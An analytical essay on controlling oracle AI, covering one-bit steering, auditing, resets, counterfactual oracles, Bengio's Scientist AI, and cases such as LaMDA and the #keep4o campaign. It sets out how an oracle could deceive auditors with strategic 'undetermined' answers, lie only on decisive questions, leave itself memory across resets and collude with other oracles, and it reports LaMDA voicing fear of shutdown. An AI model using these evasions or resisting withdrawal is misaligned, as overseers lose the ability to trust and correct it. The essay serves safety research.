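An argument takes many words, so limiting how much an oracle can say slows persuasion. But steering a reader's decision may take only enough bits to pick one of the reader's options. If a government is deciding between two policies, one bit is enough to choose between them, even if many lives depend on the choice.

An oracle can even steer its questioners without giving an answer that anyone could show to be false. *Thinking Inside the Box* gives the example of an oracle that replies "undetermined" strategically. Suppose a government asks whether each of ten reactor designs is safe, and three of them are. An honest oracle that knew this would say "yes" three times and "no" seven times. An oracle that wanted one particular safe design built could say "yes" to that one, "undetermined" to the other two and "no" to the rest. The government builds the design,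 and it works perfectly. An auditor would need to know what the oracle knew to prove that "undetermined" was dishonest.

Asking for probabilities instead would give the auditor something to score, but might not help. The oracle could give its favourite design a 100% chance of being safe, give five unsafe designs a 0% chance, and give the last four, two of which are safe, a 50% chance each. Half of the designs rated at 50% are safe, so the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. A score that also rewarded confidence would show that the oracle had done worse than it could have. But the government would have to find out whether the nine rejected designs were safe, and it would have little reason to pay for that after building the one the oracle favoured.

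A proof sketch on LessWrong goes further and tries to show that an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can get people to do anything it wants. In the sketch, the oracle has a goal of its own and answers correctly until people trust it, while working out a procedure that would achieve the goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and each digit can be the answer to a yes/no question, so the oracle can pass on the whole procedure if people ask enough questions. They then carry it out without realising what it will bring about.

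The step about strings is correct. Limiting each answer does not limit the total, so builders must also limit the number of questions. At 480 questions a day, the oracle would need about 17 days to send a kilobyte and about 46 years to send a megabyte. If a program asked a thousand questions a second, the megabyte would take just over two hours.

The sketch is much weaker on what people would do. One reader could not see why anybody would ask for a string one digit at a time. Another replied that someone could use this method to get a program the oracle was not supposed to provide. That is a real loophole, but the danger then comes from the questioner's aims, and the oracle need not manipulate anyone. A third reader objected that the sketch showed only what was technically possible and did not explain the oracle's motive. It also does not explain why anyone would treat a series of answers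 to unrelated questions as instructions.

However, people do ask for strings one digit at a time when they search a list by halves. Suppose chemists want the best drug candidate from a numbered list of a million compounds. They ask the oracle whether it is in the first half of the list, then which half of the remainder it is in, and so on. Twenty answers take them to a single compound, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each answer gives them one binary digit of the compound's number, so the oracle can lead them to any compound on the list. Their questions are sensible, and they know what to do with the result. This makes the example a better argument than the proof sketch for the claim that one-bit answers are enough for steering.

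Restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" still helps, because it can then choose only from the chemists' list, whereas an oracle that writes freely can propose a compound nobody has thought of. If people have examined every item beforehand and would accept any of them, the worst the oracle can do is choose a poor one. But the list could also be "every sequence of 31 DNA letters", and 62 yes/no answers would pick out one sequence that nobody had examined. The protection therefore depends on how carefully people have vetted the options, which limiting each answer to one bit does not ensure.

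### Resetting the oracle

Another precaution, in line with Lampson's rule against memory, is to return the oracle to the same saved state after every question, so that it can't remember which reader is lonely or which argument nearly worked last week. Staff can also ask it the same question twice, once as themselves and once posing as someone with different opinions. If the two answers to a question about an alloy differ, they know that something besides the alloy influenced the oracle's answer.

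*Thinking Inside the Box* concedes that an oracle might get around a memory reset by leaving information for its later self. If it writes a long report and someone on staff pastes part of that report into the next day's question, the oracle recovers some of its memory. Limiting the length of answers makes this harder, so the two precautions work better together than alone.

Resetting the oracle also doesn't erase its readers' memory that the last 400 answers were right, so they trust the next one accordingly. Since the oracle starts from the same state each time, it can work out what it would have said before without remembering it. If it plans to answer honestly until the questions become important, it doesn't need a record of how long it has been honest, because it can judge whether the current question is important enough to lie about.

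### A thousand clean answers

Staff can check a random sample of the answers. Suppose they check 1,000 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same calculation to surgeons who had seen no serious complications with a new operation. With no complications in n cases, the upper limit on the risk is roughly 3/n.

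A low error rate offers little protection against an adversary that can choose when to err. If the oracle has told one decisive lie in 10,000 answers and the staff check 1,000 at random, they have a 10% chance of catching it. To raise that to 95%, they would have to check 9,500. A sample without errors is better evidence that the oracle isn't careless, because careless errors would be spread across many answers.

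*Thinking Inside the Box* acknowledges that the calculation also assumes the oracle cannot tell which answers people will check. This is difficult to arrange, because people can check some kinds of answer much more easily than others. If an oracle were honest about alloys but dishonest about the long-term effects of a tax, people could learn nothing about its answers on tax from a thousand correct answers about alloys. Staff could mix in economic questions whose answers they already know, perhaps from unpublished records, but they would have to disguise these questions well enough to fool something more intelligent than themselves. Even an undetectable check would catch only false answers, so it would miss the oracle that recommended one safe reactor, because nobody could prove any of its answers false.

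### Asking a second oracle

Builders could also put the same question to several oracles and trust an answer only if the oracles agree on it. If three oracles each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in 8,000.

The authors recognised one weakness, which is that the oracles may coordinate. They might pass messages through the people who question them all, or predict each other's replies without communicating. Even without coordinating, they might give the same false answer because it serves them all. For example, three oracles that would each benefit from more computing power have the same reason to recommend a new computing centre.

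Comparing two oracles' answers to detect lies works best when the answers are long. If both oracles lie about a number with a thousand possible values, they are unlikely to choose the same false value unless they have some way to coordinate, whereas honest oracles will both give the true one. But if both lie in answer to a yes/no question, they always agree, because only one false answer is available. Builders who shorten answers to limit persuasion therefore make it easier for dishonest oracles to corroborate each other. They could avoid this by having a computer compare the full answers and pass only a short result to the staff, provided that nobody reads the full answers.

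### A discouraging exercise

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* that analysing the proposed controls was "a generally discouraging exercise". Except for the physical barriers, they found the methods "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous", and they warned against naively relying on a simulated world of the kind Chalmers recommended. They were more hopeful about controlling an oracle's motivation, though this would require a better understanding of how AI motivation works. One such approach is to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers, an idea that researchers developed from 2017 onwards.

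They still thought that oracles were probably safer than unrestricted AI and worth further research. They thought it would be simpler to keep a system contained and its answers accurate than to make a system safe to release, and a box makes many other precautions easier to apply. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, went further and called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, though he warned that people could fall into traps, succumb to social engineering or become dependent on an oracle.

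If everything else stays the same, he is right. A system outside a box could do anything it can do by answering questions from inside one, and it would have other means as well. But the box may change how people behave. They might act on advice from an oracle that they would distrust from an AI at large, and a project that would not dare to build an unrestricted AI might build an oracle. If a box cuts the risk from each system to a tenth but leads eleven projects to go ahead instead of one, the total risk rises slightly.

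Armstrong also argued on LessWrong that an oracle's goal would be easier to specify, because people with violently opposed values could all tell an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately, even though they would want very different things from an AI that ran the world. Readers replied that the disagreement would return as soon as somebody asked a question. A safe oracle would answer a tyrant as accurately as anyone else, and no questioner could be sure that telling it to answer "accurately" would rule out an answer like the DNA sequence.

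A later exchange on the same forum concerned what would happen if containment succeeded. One participant complained that the oracle papers of this period discussed only whether containment could work, which gave the impression that a contained oracle would be enough for a good outcome. Another replied that the researchers who had made useful progress on oracles all knew it would not be enough. According to this reply, they expected catastrophe if several organisations had oracles for any length of time, and were asking whether a single organisation that had the only oracle for six months could use it to make the world safe. That organisation would be under great pressure to ask broad questions and act on the answers at once, but the precautions in the 2012 paper all require it to limit its questions and check the answers more.

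## 2017 onwards: oracles designed to gain nothing by manipulation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more hopeful about changing an oracle's motives than about restricting its answers. Armstrong had described one way to change a system's motives in 2010, called "utility indifference". Builders adjust the system's goal so that its expected score is the same whether or not a chosen event happens, which leaves it no reason to cause or prevent that event. For an oracle, the event would be somebody reading its answer.

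Builders could easily make an oracle indifferent to what its readers do if its answers did not have to be useful. They could switch it off, without any reward, before anyone read its answers. Nothing readers did afterwards could benefit it, but it would also have no reason to tell them the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that were meant to be useful as well as safe. They designed for a worst case in which the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, escape would bring it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in that position would give such an answer.

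### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Their first design is the counterfactual oracle. Each time it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which a machine hides the answer from everyone for good. An automated system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

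R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the squared error. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 always costs 4 points, while an answer of 8 costs nothing half the time and 16 points the other half, or 8 on average.

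The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it does best by giving the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*. An unread answer cannot affect F, so the oracle can improve its score only by predicting better. A message that would persuade people to release the oracle gains it nothing, because the reward is zero if people read the message, and if they do not, the message is scored as a very inaccurate forecast.

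The answers can be any length, since the design's safety does not depend on limiting the number of bits. The oracle can answer many questions at once and receive the sum of the scores. It can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. Under one suitable scoring rule, an honest forecaster's average score is the square of that probability, so naming a flu strain with a 50% chance of dominating the winter scores 0.25, while naming one with a 30% chance scores only 0.09.

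However, if builders erase only one answer in a hundred, an oracle that needs a thousand scored examples to learn must answer about 100,000 questions. They must also keep an erased answer hidden even when it is a flood warning.

### A forecast that makes itself true

To show the design's effect, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and each company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The results for a company that would have earned 6 are as follows.

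| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 13.2 |

The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would look for a number x that satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so it would predict 10.5 and be exactly right. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true partly because people read it.

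The second oracle has raised the company's profit by three quarters without having any goal for the company. It doesn't even need to understand that people are reading its forecasts. If its builders retrain it on the latest published result each time, its forecasts go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and so on, closing 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5 at every step. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of forecasting performative prediction, following a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

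Only one forecast is self-consistent for this company, so scoring the oracle on accuracy determines its answer. Other questions have several self-consistent forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, gave the example of an election in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If voters trust an AI enough to follow its forecast, it can name either candidate and be right. Accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either forecast, so whatever else influences its choice, even a quirk of its training, decides the election.

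A counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting the election that would take place if nobody saw its forecast. But its forecast can be wrong once people read it. In the company experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. With these formulas, its published forecasts would always fall short of the actual profit by 30% of the original profit. Such errors matter to an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn, but not to a health ministry that needs to know how an epidemic would develop without a warning before deciding whether to issue one.

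### Questions without readers, and second oracles

The automated system must be able to score an answer that nobody has read. Doctors who ask whether a new treatment works will learn something only if they would test the treatment even after an erasure. They cannot test only the treatments that the oracle recommends, because after an erasure they do not know what it recommended. This rules out many things people would want from an oracle, such as a plan nobody has thought of, because nobody can try a plan they haven't seen. The scoring system must also be immune to manipulation, because only its response to the answer still affects the reward.

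Asking a second oracle can undo the design. Suppose the first oracle's answer is erased and the staff, who still want a forecast, put the same question to another oracle and publish its answer. If the second oracle answers 6, the company earns 7.8. A first oracle that predicts this will answer 7.8, since the company will earn that amount after an erasure. If the staff always replace an erased answer, and every oracle expects them to, the forecasts climb towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling value the design was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insisted that nobody may ask the question again after an erasure.

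### Choosing from a safe list

Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its builders believe cannot lead to its release. The builders can make this list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The oracle is scored on one question at a time and gains nothing from later ones. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone.

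People read these answers, so if they ask which company's shares will do best next week, they can act on the reply, watch the market and then reward the oracle according to the rank of the company it named. With five companies, naming the best earns 1, the second 0.75, and so on down to 0 for the worst. But because people can act on the answer, self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. Suppose the two leading companies are heading for gains of 25 and 24 points, and being named adds 3. Naming either one puts it first, so the oracle's choice decides which company wins. If being named adds only half a point, the first company wins whichever one the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended questions like the second case, where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

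They also suggested a way to ask about things that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund. The funder funds both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, but then the judges should not know which project the oracle chose, because its reputation may affect their verdict.

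The list protects better against escape than against steering, because a single bit can be enough to steer the questioner. Protection against steering comes from scoring each question separately, as with the rain forecaster, which had nothing to gain from next year's satellite.

Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose builders trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half before asking for the second, they can reward the first oracle and switch it off. But if they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles gain by each supplying half of a message that gets them released. The builders would miss this danger if they had checked the 32 possible messages for each half but not all 1,024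 combinations.

### Erased answers as training examples

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out that the first design is close to ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a program compares a model's answer with a correct one, the label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. An "erasure" means that the current question becomes a training example. Otherwise, people use the answer and the model learns nothing from it. The labels must come from a source that the model's answer cannot influence.

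Random selection matters because the choice comes after the model has answered. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the same arrangement in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the model cannot predict which questions it will learn from, there can be no noticeable difference between those questions and the ones people rely on.

The first stage of training a language model has part of this structure. The model guesses the next word of something a person has already written, and a program checks the guess. Nobody reads the guess, and it cannot change the text, so this stage doesn't reward manipulation. But it lacks the random selection. Developers train the model on old text and then use it on new questions, which may differ in ways that matter. Later models also learn from text that people wrote after reading earlier models' answers. Developers usually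 then train the model on human ratings, which again ties its score to readers' reactions.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post described a similar problem with rival oracles. If several firms run their own counterfactual oracles for the stock market and erase their forecasts on different days, each oracle learns from days when the others' forecasts were public. Together, the oracles could learn to make the manipulative predictions that each firm had tried to prevent. The firms could avoid this by erasing all their forecasts on the same days, but competitors may not want to coordinate.

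Wei Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the 2017 designs safe without qualification. For instance, a hostile government might one day control the training signal, and an oracle that predicted this might start giving answers that suited that government. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than the score its builders intended. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a model might look for ways to tamper with that machine, like a chess system that falsifies its count of wins.

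The training method can also create an incentive to manipulate. A commenter called Ofer imagined a method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and scrambles it completely when it fails. An honest model that succeeds nine times in ten would get through a hundred rounds unchanged about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that used its answers to make later questions easier might get through every time, although each round scores only the current question. Wei Dai noted that the usual method, which adjusts a model slightly to reduce its error on the current example, doesn't favour such models in this way. Another participant still thought that training might produce them, because models with goals that extend beyond the current question may be easier to find.

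### Bengio's Scientist AI

A model can also manipulate people without gaining anything by it. Human writing is full of flattery, threats and pleas for mercy, and a model that predicts such writing well can produce more of it. Bengio thinks models pick up human drives such as self-preservation in this way. His alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to explain what people write without imitating them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

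*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of a system whose core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor's training data separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that somebody said something. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that its author made that claim. To explain the claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the Earth is flat, and it can conclude that the author is mistaken. People can then ask it whether a statement is true instead of whether a person would say it.

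The second requirement is called consequence-invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens after its release may count for or against it in that round of training. Its builders may not even choose between two saved versions based on which did better with the public. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change does not improve its training score.

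In the interview, Bengio said earlier researchers had thought the only way to train an oracle was to reward good predictions, which could lead it to lie now to make later predictions easier. But Armstrong and O'Rourke had already removed this incentive by rewarding the oracle for one answer at a time, and only for answers nobody read. A larger difference is that the earlier designs try to make safe use of a machine that may already have the goal of escaping, whereas Bengio hopes to train Scientist AI so that it never develops that goal.

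In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while increasing the third, whereas a box limits only the means to act.

The Predictor also handles self-fulfilling predictions differently. It treats publication as an action whose effects it can forecast, so it could in principle produce the whole table for the company above, including the 6 that a counterfactual oracle would give. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication, here 10.5. Sometimes no such forecast exists. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, and otherwise crowd onto it, every forecast is wrong. The scaffold can then publish the forecast with the smallest error.

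If several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the election, the scaffold chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. It can also withhold the answer. This is better than leaving the choice to a quirk of training, but it lets whoever writes the rules influence the outcome. For an election, withholding the forecast is probably the only rule both parties would accept.

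### How far the guarantee reaches

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones, and find the group in which dangerous Predictors are most common before training. The chance is at most the dangerous share of that group, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any group. If the share is one in a billion and training can increase it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

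The proof takes a few lines once both numbers are given, but nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The paper argues that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and the training does not reward such coordination. Its example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If each error has an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

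The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is meant only to give a sense of scale. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly learned that users who joke are in no danger could make thousands of these mistakes at once, and the relevant probability would then be that of learning one bad rule. The argument also leaves out harms that need only one wrong answer, such as an oracle tipping a ministry towards one of three good vaccines.

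Only consequence-invariance itself can protect against steering of that kind, and the paper tests it on a toy problem. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the Predictor publishes a chance of an upward move between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. If accuracy were the only requirement, a Predictor could steer the number toward any value. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat up and down symmetrically, so it cannot drive the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still hold the number near zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

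Real choices are seldom so symmetrical. In an election, for example, the candidates have different records, so it is unclear how much the formal condition would rule out. The paper acknowledges that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which it does not analyse. It requires the symmetry only in the training process, because an imperfect Predictor will make some lopsided errors.

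LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and the safety of larger agents built around the Predictor. The last exclusion matters because Bengio now plans to build such agents. An agent of this kind would ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm, then choose an action accordingly. Tallinn warned in 2011 that a simple program could turn a tool into an agent in much this way. Bengio proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the chooser does not learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. He believes similar mathematics will cover the combination, but the 2026 proof does not.

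Critics also doubt that the Predictor would be safe or capable enough on its own. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that if someone asked the Predictor how to cure cancer, its honest answer might include building an agent to do the work. This is a good point, and LawZero relies on a harm check to catch such answers. The post also argues that learning what causes what requires acting on the world. This argument is weaker, because the Predictor can learn from other people's experiments, although it would have to wait for them to run new ones. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports a more practical worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

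The 2026 paper contains no results from a trained system. Bengio wants to begin with small models and with existing language models retrained on the new kind of data. He expects retraining to make the language models more honest, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply to them because it requires a network trained from scratch by the new method.

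## Assistants since 2022: what became of the box and the gatekeeper

The companies that brought conversational AI to the public did not adopt any of these oracle designs or build a box. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At first it resembled an oracle, because it could only answer questions in a chat window and had no access to the web. In February 2023 Microsoft gave its Bing search engine a chatbot that was based on an OpenAI model and could read current web pages. On 23 March, 113 days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced plugins that would let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, for instance to look up flights.

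OpenAI had considered the danger of web access earlier, in 2021, when it described WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching Bing and following links. The company judged that the model was far from able to exploit this access dangerously, but warned that the risk would grow as models became more capable. It was probably right about WebGPT, but it did not specify at what point a later model should be disconnected.

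A week after the plugin announcement, game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards a goal and then carries it out. This is very close to the "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and that Karnofsky thought no sensible owner would write. In April another user gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and got no further. The user had shown no caution, so the experiment was harmless only because the model was weak.

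Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, look back on the old debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics had assured them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that it would deal only with highly trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers, an idea that now "seems rather quaint" to them. At the time, they mostly accepted for the sake of argument that the AI could be boxed, and asked what use it would be. They used to reply that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but cannot cure cancer.

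A few participants in the old forum discussions had expected something closer to what happened, because programmers were already connecting machine-learning projects to the internet without hesitation. The critics of boxing may also have helped to bring this about. Developers who accepted that no box could hold a superintelligence may have concluded that boxes were pointless for weaker systems too, although Chalmers and Shulman had both thought them worthwhile there. Money is a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an assistant that can search the web and read its user's email earns more than one that cannot, and that a company that held back would fall behind a less careful one. Vinge made much the same argument about competition in 1993.

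### Lemoine and LaMDA

The closest real counterpart to the early scene with a gatekeeper took place a few months before ChatGPT came out. Google employees were testing LaMDA, an unreleased language model for dialogue. One of them was Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer who had worked at Google for about seven years. InDaily Queensland's *I'm not a robot* (2022) summarises his account, in which LaMDA called itself a person and asked Google to treat it as an employee and not as property. Lemoine transcribed nine conversations with it. In one, according to the newsletter report *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the chatbot discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

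Lemoine submitted an argument to Google that LaMDA was sentient. Google investigated and found no good evidence for this. He also spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as the company's unethical treatment of the model. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June 2022, saying he had leaked confidential information and taken provocative steps such as trying to hire a lawyer, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. His story appeared in the *Washington Post* the following weekend, and Google dismissed him in July.

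Lemoine disputed the part about the lawyer. In Lodewick (2022), *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, he said that LaMDA asked him to find an attorney, that he invited one to his house, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" after the two talked. He called himself "just the catalyst". He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began filing papers, and that the lawyer backed off when large firms threatened him. Google denied sending the letter.

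A boxed AI that wanted to get out might well ask for a lawyer, but so might a model trained, as LaMDA was, to continue conversations plausibly, once the conversation turned to whether it was a person with rights. In the transcript Lemoine published, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient and asks whether that is true, and LaMDA agrees. He could have learned more by starting other conversations from the opposite assumption to see whether LaMDA agreed with that too, or by checking whether it asked for help from employees who had never mentioned rights. Lemoine published no test of either kind, so his account is very weak evidence that the model was pursuing anything beyond the conversation.

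Lemoine's case is better evidence about gatekeepers. He knew what LaMDA was, and nobody had offered him a cure or threatened him, yet he risked his job for it. According to Bloomberg's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* (2022), he wrote that he had reached his conclusion "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist". This is one case against the suggestion that people with firm, simple moral convictions would make the safest gatekeepers.

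Still, Lemoine could not release LaMDA himself, and he did not convince the colleagues who could, as one would expect from Sandberg's comparison with prisons. In March 2023, nine months after suspending him, Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public. It was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

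In the second case the advocates were customers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) gives similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who had cried all morning. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had not let them choose. Lai thinks this anger turned private grievances into a campaign about rights, though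 the posts can show only that the anger and the campaign occurred together.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now offered more of that warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

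The second campaign was bigger. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final withdrawal. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29% appealed to users' rights. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to open-source the model. The campaign's press release, in the Chinese version *#keep4o 社群新聞稿* (2026), demanded renewed access, a signed apology and publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew the model on the date it had announced.

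Publishing the weights would have been a full escape, because anyone with enough computing power could have run a copy and OpenAI could never have withdrawn it. Thousands of people were asking the company to let the model out, and some of them were plainly devoted to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. Wu records the remark, which the campaigners resented.

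None of this shows that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service. It might have done so by encouraging users, across many separate conversations, to depend on it and to protest. Or OpenAI might have produced a warm, often flattering model that people liked, and they protested when they lost it, as viewers do when a channel cancels a favourite programme. The known facts fit the second explanation, and neither Lai nor Wu offers evidence for the first. But they studied public posts, which show what users felt but not what the model had told them. Private conversations could settle the matter if GPT-4o raised its own withdrawal in them unprompted, or pressed the point harder with journalists and OpenAI employees than with anyone else. A sad reply to a user who has just told GPT-4o that OpenAI is about to delete it would prove as little as LaMDA's agreement with Lemoine.

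The model's motives did not affect the immediate result. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after its first removal, and one of the main reasons was that users were fond of it. The larger campaign in 2026 failed, perhaps because OpenAI had by then built much of what people liked into later models and had fewer customers to lose.

### One gatekeeper and a billion questioners

Google suspended Lemoine, but OpenAI had no comparable way to deal with several thousand customers, none of whom had special access. More than a billion people now use AI. Hardly any of them could release a model, but they consult assistants about their votes, savings, jobs and friends.

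Users still do part of the gatekeeper's job. When they connect an assistant to a mailbox, or let it run commands without asking first, they give it wider access, which is a small escape. The assistant rarely needs any skill to get this access, because the company that sells it already offers the option on screen. Access to one mailbox also gives an AI much less than the key to the box would have given Vinge's prisoner.

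An assistant that is already online would gain little by persuading someone to let it out, so the fourth premise, the reader's power to act, now matters mainly for steering what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general point with Alice, the only person their imaginary AI may talk to. If Alice builds technology that the AI designed and that she doesn't fully understand, she has become the AI's arms and legs. They complain that readers take this as a claim about persuading a paranoid gatekeeper, when it applies equally to an Alice who is doing exactly what her employer asked.

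A public assistant has many questioners, each with little influence. Suppose that 20 million voters ask the same assistant about an election, and its answers move one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other. Those 100,000 people change the margin by 200,000 votes. In the AI-box games, a gatekeeper won by holding out, but an assistant can fail to persuade almost everyone and still decide a close election. Experiments are needed to determine whether text can move even one voter in 200.

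Small effects add up in this way only if they point in the same direction. The biases of a million human advisers partly cancel out, whereas every copy of a model has the same ones. This makes a biased assistant more dangerous than a biased adviser, but also easier to catch. Suppose a researcher asks a model 40,000 times to choose between two equally good options. An even-handed model would pick the first about 20,000 times, with a standard deviation of 100. If a bias switched one answer in a hundred to the first option, the count would be about 20,400, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Nobody could have run such a test on the one secret conversation between a boxed AI and its gatekeeper.

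In practice, few questions have two equally good answers, so the researcher would have to argue about what an even-handed count is. An assistant that remembers its users may also answer a stranger's test question differently from the same question asked by someone it has talked to for a year.

### Boxes for unreleased models

In 2026 the leading companies began to confine some of their models after all. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model was good at hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August the company described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

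OpenAI went further with models still in training. They now work with a stored copy of the web, as Kitson (2026) explained in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, although some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. On 18 November the company set out the whole arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. At the research stage it relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three layers of isolation and a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A large team of agents can still do a lot in that time. OpenAI once set 10,000 of them to work on a single mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds a team that size does about four days of one agent's work.

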